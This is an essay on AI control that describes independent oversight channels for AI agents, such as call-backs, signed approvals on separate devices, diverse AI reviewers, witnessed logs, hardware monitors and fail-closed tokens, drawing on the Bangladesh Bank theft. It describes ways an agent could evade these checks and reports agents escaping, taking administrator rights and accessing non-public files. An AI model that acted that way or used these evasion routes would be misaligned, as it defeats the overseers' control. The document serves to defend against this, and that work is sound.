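Systems built separately can share causes of failure that are hard to see. In Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification. Each program had to decide whether radar data showed a threat. In a million tests, six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But several programs failed on the same test far more often than independence would predict, and eight programs failed at once on some tests. Students had made some of the same mistakes, probably because parts of the problem were hard for everyone. The experiment covered only one problem,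 but it is a good reason not to assume that systems will fail independently just because separate teams built them.

Even 11 in 10,000 is optimistic against a capable adversary, because the calculation treats failures as accidents. An adversary who learns that both checks rely on one login server will attack that server, and compromising it makes both checks fail every time. The thieves in Dhaka didn't have to defeat the printer and the database separately. They also appear to have deliberately chosen the weekend, when an empty office in New York made e-mail, phone and fax useless at the same time.

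An adversary can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has an 11 in 10,000 chance of passing both checks, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9989^1000, or about 67%. If each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance, it would be about 10%.

Designers should therefore look for anything whose loss would defeat two checks at once. There are five places to start.

- **Keys.** Whoever steals a key that signs both approvals and log entries can approve an action and then falsify the record of it.
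- **Administrators.** One person, or one stolen login, should not be able to change both the agent's permissions and the monitor's settings.
- **Network.** A stop order should have a route that the agent can't reach or overload.
- **Software.** Two checks that use the same signature library will accept the same forgery.
- **Recovery.** If one help desk can reset both approvers' accounts, one convincing caller can replace them both.

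Two checks can't be completely independent, since the same organisation usually pays for both and chooses who runs them. Reducing their shared dependencies is still more useful than adding another check with the same dependencies.

### Calling back on a number recorded in advance

The simplest out-of-band verification is a call to a number the company recorded beforehand. An operator who receives a stop order should pause the system first and then call.

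The second path needs the protections in NIST's rules for confirming logins. The rules exclude e-mail because an intruder may need only a password to read it, and others can intercept or redirect it. A confirmation code must have at least six digits, work only once and expire within ten minutes, and the service must limit wrong guesses. Changing the registered phone number must follow the same procedure as adding a new login device.

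A call-back is only as reliable as the directory the number comes from. An agent that can edit the company's contact list can redirect the call to an accomplice. The list used for oversight should therefore be stored where the agent can't edit it, and a printed copy may be worth keeping.

NIST allows both paths to end on the same phone or laptop if the device keeps them separate. This rule is reasonable for ordinary logins but too weak when the AI agent being overseen works on the same device.

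The main cost is keeping someone on duty at both ends. After the theft, the New York Fed set up a 24-hour emergency line for some 250 account holders, mostly central banks, a source told Das and Spicer. Such a line would have given Bangladesh Bank someone to talk to on Saturday. But whoever answers has to decide whether the caller is genuine, and a familiar voice is weak evidence now that anyone can clone one.

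### Approving the exact action on a separate device

A phone call suits rare and important decisions. For more frequent ones, the approver can sign the action itself:

1. The server that will carry out the action writes an exact description of it and adds a random value that it has never used before.
2. It sends both to a device with its own screen and private key, which the agent can't reach.
3. The device displays the description, and the approver reads it.
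4. If the approver agrees, the device signs a hash of the description and the random value.
5. The server checks the signature and carries out that action once.

If the agent changes the recipient of a payment after the approver has signed, the hash no longer matches and the server rejects the payment. If the agent alters what appears on the approver's laptop, the separate device still shows the real recipient. With such a system, the false order for $20 million to Sri Lanka would have had to be shown to a Bangladesh Bank employee before the Fed accepted it.

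Many companies use something weaker, a phone message with an "approve" button. NIST no longer accepts this for logins, because attackers sent people repeated requests until someone approved one to make them stop. The user must now copy a code between the login page and the phone. Picking the right number from a short list doesn't count, because people can guess it. The code shows that the person is taking part in the login but not what they are agreeing to, so an approval for an AI agent also needs a description of the action.

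The method requires one device per approver and perhaps a minute per decision. It works best when the action fits on a small screen, as a payment does. For a code change of 3,000 lines, the approver has to rely on a summary. If the agent writes that summary, it is in effect describing its own request to the person who judges it, so separate software should produce the summary from the change.

Even an exact description can leave out what an approver needs to know. *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (Vuksan, 2026) describes a campaign in which attackers wrote the documentation of malicious packages to convince AI coding assistants more than human developers. In one case, a coding agent added such a package to a cryptocurrency trading project. An approver who saw only the package's name would have had no reason to refuse.

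### Several approvers, human or AI

Requiring two approvals protects against one careless or dishonest person. If each of two people wrongly approves 5% of harmful requests, and they judge independently, both approve 0.25%. But if the second person sees that the first has approved and clicks without reading, the figure stays near 5%. Each approver should decide before seeing the other's answer and, where possible, work from separate information. This takes longer, and it can delay urgent work when an approver is unavailable.

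Companies increasingly use AI models as reviewers because people can't read everything that agents do. Using several models helps less than using the same number of independent reviewers, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

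More capable models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

Choosing a reviewer from a different developer may do little to prevent shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this with 15 models that judged whether statements were true. They read the judgments from the models' internal activity. With one method of reading them, the correlation between errors was 0.26 for pairs from different families, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But both models in a mixed pair still accepted the same false statement 8.9% of the time, compared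 with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

Their formula helps explain this. If two reviewers have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation r, both are wrong with probability p² + r × p × (1 − p). When p is large, chance overlap (the p² term) accounts for much of this probability, so a more accurate reviewer helps more than one whose errors are less correlated. When p is 1%, correlation accounts for almost all of it. Lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 would then reduce joint failures from about 37 to 27 in 10,000, a useful improvement but still far above the 1 in 10,000 expected if errors were independent.

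These experiments used fixed questions, and an agent looking for a reviewer's blind spots could do more damage. If the reviewer is a copy of the agent's own model, the agent might predict quite well what the reviewer will miss. That is a reason to use a different developer's model as the reviewer, even if it catches only a few more ordinary mistakes.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a test for shared errors that doesn't require knowing the right answers. The tester asks each reviewer about a statement and its opposite, for example that a command sends data outside the company and that it doesn't. A reviewer that accepts both is wrong about one of them, and if two reviewers do so, they share an error. The test misses cases where both confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one. In the researchers' example, it would find six of ten shared errors. Passing the test therefore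 doesn't guarantee that two models have no shared errors, but failing it is a clear reason not to treat their reviews as independent.

### Copying the log to outside witnesses

As part of a security programme launched after the theft, Swift offered banks a record of their messages that thieves inside the banks' systems could not change. In *Swift announces new security tool to strengthen customer fraud controls*, Swift (2016) promised daily reports based on its own copies of each bank's messages, sent to the bank's payments and compliance teams through a separate channel. One report summarises the day's activity, and another lists large or unusual payments and new combinations of sender and recipient. Swift's *Frequently asked questions about Daily Validation Reports* adds that intruders could bypass fraud-detection tools running on a bank's compromised systems.

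The reports need little setup, but they come only once a day. CFO, a finance magazine, relays a warning that thieves could send orders just after a report. At Bangladesh Bank, a report on Friday morning might still have exposed the orders a day earlier if someone in compliance had read it over the weekend. A daily report is too slow for AI agents. An event at a random time would take 12 hours on average to appear in one, and the agents at Hugging Face became administrators in less than 13 hours.

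An AI agent's requests can pass through a gateway that writes each one to a log before forwarding it. The log uses the same hash tree as a transparency log, and every minute the gateway sends the latest top hash to several outside witnesses. A witness signs the new hash only after checking that the log still contains everything it contained a minute earlier. An intruder who controls the gateway can therefore secretly rewrite at most the last minute of entries.

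At 32 bytes a minute, the hashes take up only 46,080 bytes a day. They prove that a record has changed but can't restore it, so a second organisation also has to keep a full copy. That copy is a risk because the log may contain passwords and customers' data. Encryption protects the contents if the gateway's administrators don't control the only decryption key.

Witnesses can't verify that an entry was true when the gateway wrote it, and they have no record of actions that bypassed the gateway. Blocking other routes out of the agent's environment therefore matters as much as protecting the log.

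### Monitoring from separate hardware

An agent that becomes administrator of its server can switch off a monitoring program running there. *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform* (NVIDIA, 2026), a reference design for monitoring agents published in September, addresses this by running the monitor, Sentry, on a data processing unit, which handles a server's network traffic and has its own processor. An intruder can fully compromise the agent's server without gaining control of the monitor. In *Inside NVIDIA Sentry*, NVIDIA (2026) says that the system also governs agents' requests for access and can contain a threat in milliseconds.

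Vuksan thinks this puts enforcement in the right place but points to two gaps. First, a rule can allow an agent to install a package without verifying that the package is genuine. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped through a package service that was trusted because they needed it to install their tools. Second, Sentry depends on particular NVIDIA hardware. Vuksan works for ReversingLabs, which inspects packages and is an NVIDIA partner, so the emphasis on inspection is unsurprising, but the July case supports it.

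Dependence on one supplier is the larger concern for oversight. If every monitor in a company runs the same firmware, one flaw could make them all fail. Buying a second supplier's equipment for the most important systems would reduce that risk, but it would also mean more hardware and two products for staff to learn. An independent monitor also needs its own administrators, because separate hardware gives little protection if the same stolen login controls both machines.

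### What happens when the messages stop

An adversary may find it easier to block a message than to forge one. In Dhaka, the missing confirmations had no effect on the payments. A safer system would stop when an expected message doesn't arrive.

Knight and Leveson describe how Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the programs' results differed. An AI agent's access can similarly end by default if its token lasts ten minutes and a separate service renews it only while reports keep arriving and nobody has ordered a stop. If an intruder cuts off the channel, other servers start to refuse the agent within ten minutes, whether or not it cooperates. The agent must not be able to reach the key that signs the tokens, or it could renew its own.

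The drawback is that ordinary network failures also interrupt work, and anyone who can disrupt the channel can halt the system. A backup route for the reports is the better remedy. Companies will be tempted to make the token last a day instead, but that removes most of the benefit.

Stopping an agent is also not safe everywhere. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If they disagreed by more than a set amount, the slat and flap system disconnected after a short delay, and the crew used backup procedures to keep flying. An agent that manages a hospital's oxygen supply needs a simple fallback that works without it. If nobody has built one, people must choose between the danger of stopping the agent and the danger of letting it run, and they will hesitate to send a stop order.

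### Rehearsing the replacement of keys

The keys that sign approvals and stop orders will eventually be lost, stolen or broken by advances in mathematics, and the people in charge will have to replace them without losing control of the system. They should create spare keys in advance, register the public halves on every server that accepts orders, and keep the private halves offline in another place. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on 5 December are a good reason to use a different signature algorithm for the spare keys.

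A rehearsal shows whether staff can switch to the spare key. They withdraw the current key without warning their colleagues, switch to the spare, and send a harmless test order to every server. They also send one signed with the old key and confirm that every server rejects it. This last test is essential because a key can keep working after it should have been retired, as Microsoft's 2016 key did for years. Some rehearsals should take place at night or on a holiday to check that staff can still reach emergency contacts. Bangladesh Bank's staff had to search the Fed's website for them during an emergency.

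Rehearsals take staff time and may interrupt service. An attacker could also exploit the replacement procedure by convincing staff that a key is lost and getting them to register a false one. Requiring several people to meet in person, as in key ceremonies, makes this much harder. It also slows replacement, so one of the spare keys should be able to stop the system but not approve anything.

### Tired approvers, new ways in and dismissed alerts

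The most serious objection is that approvers who see hundreds of requests will start to approve them by habit, and no signature scheme solves this. At the New York Fed, about ten people processed payment requests. They might manually review hundreds in a day, mainly checking format, authentication and sanctions. The false orders from Dhaka were unusual in ways those checks didn't cover. Most went to individuals, whereas none of Bangladesh Bank's 285 orders in the previous eight months had.

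The best response is to ask people for approval less often. Fixed limits can handle routine actions, so approvers see perhaps five requests a day instead of 200. At one minute each, 200 requests take more than three hours, and few people would read the last as carefully as the first. The company can also plant harmless test requests that should be refused. If approvers accept half of them, the approval step provides much less protection than intended.

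Another objection is that each extra channel gives an intruder another way in. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can make a system less reliable because it adds parts that can fail. Whether an extra channel helps an intruder depends on how the channels are combined. Suppose an intruder has an independent 1% chance of forging a message on each of two channels. The chance of getting a forged approval through is 1.99% if either channel is enough and 0.01% if both must agree. Approvals should therefore need every channel, while a stop order should work through any of them. This makes false stops more likely, but that is usually an acceptable tradeoff.

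The last objection is that people may dismiss an alert that does arrive. Huda later explained ignoring the dead printer, in the South China Morning Post's *Faulty printer and software led to theft of US$81 million*: "Since such glitches happened before, we thought it was a common problem." That was a sensible guess, since a printer that stops printing is usually just broken. OpenAI's staff made a similar judgment in June 2026, when they let a test continue after a security alert.

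A fixed rule works better than telling people to be more vigilant, which is unlikely to change this. Under such a rule, payments stop and someone calls New York if no confirmation arrives within an hour. Making an exception should require the agreement of a colleague who has no stake in the work continuing. Alerts should also go to the people who may be harmed. Vuksan reports that an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on an Australian government health statistics portal in June 2026, and that the agency running the portal did not find out until 10 September, so it could not respond for more than two months.

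### A checklist for judging a channel

1. Could the AI system, or someone who controls its servers, change a report before an outsider has a copy?
2. How soon would anyone notice that a report was missing, and what would they have to do?
3. Does the approver see the exact action on a device that the agent can't reach?
4. Which single key, administrator, network, program or help desk could defeat two of the checks?
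5. Who answers the emergency number at 3 a.m. on a holiday, and when did someone last call it?
6. Can one person stop the system, and does restarting it take more than one?
7. What does the system do when the channel goes silent, and is that safe?
8. How long did the last key replacement take, and did every server reject the old key?
9. How many of the last ten planted test requests did the approvers refuse?
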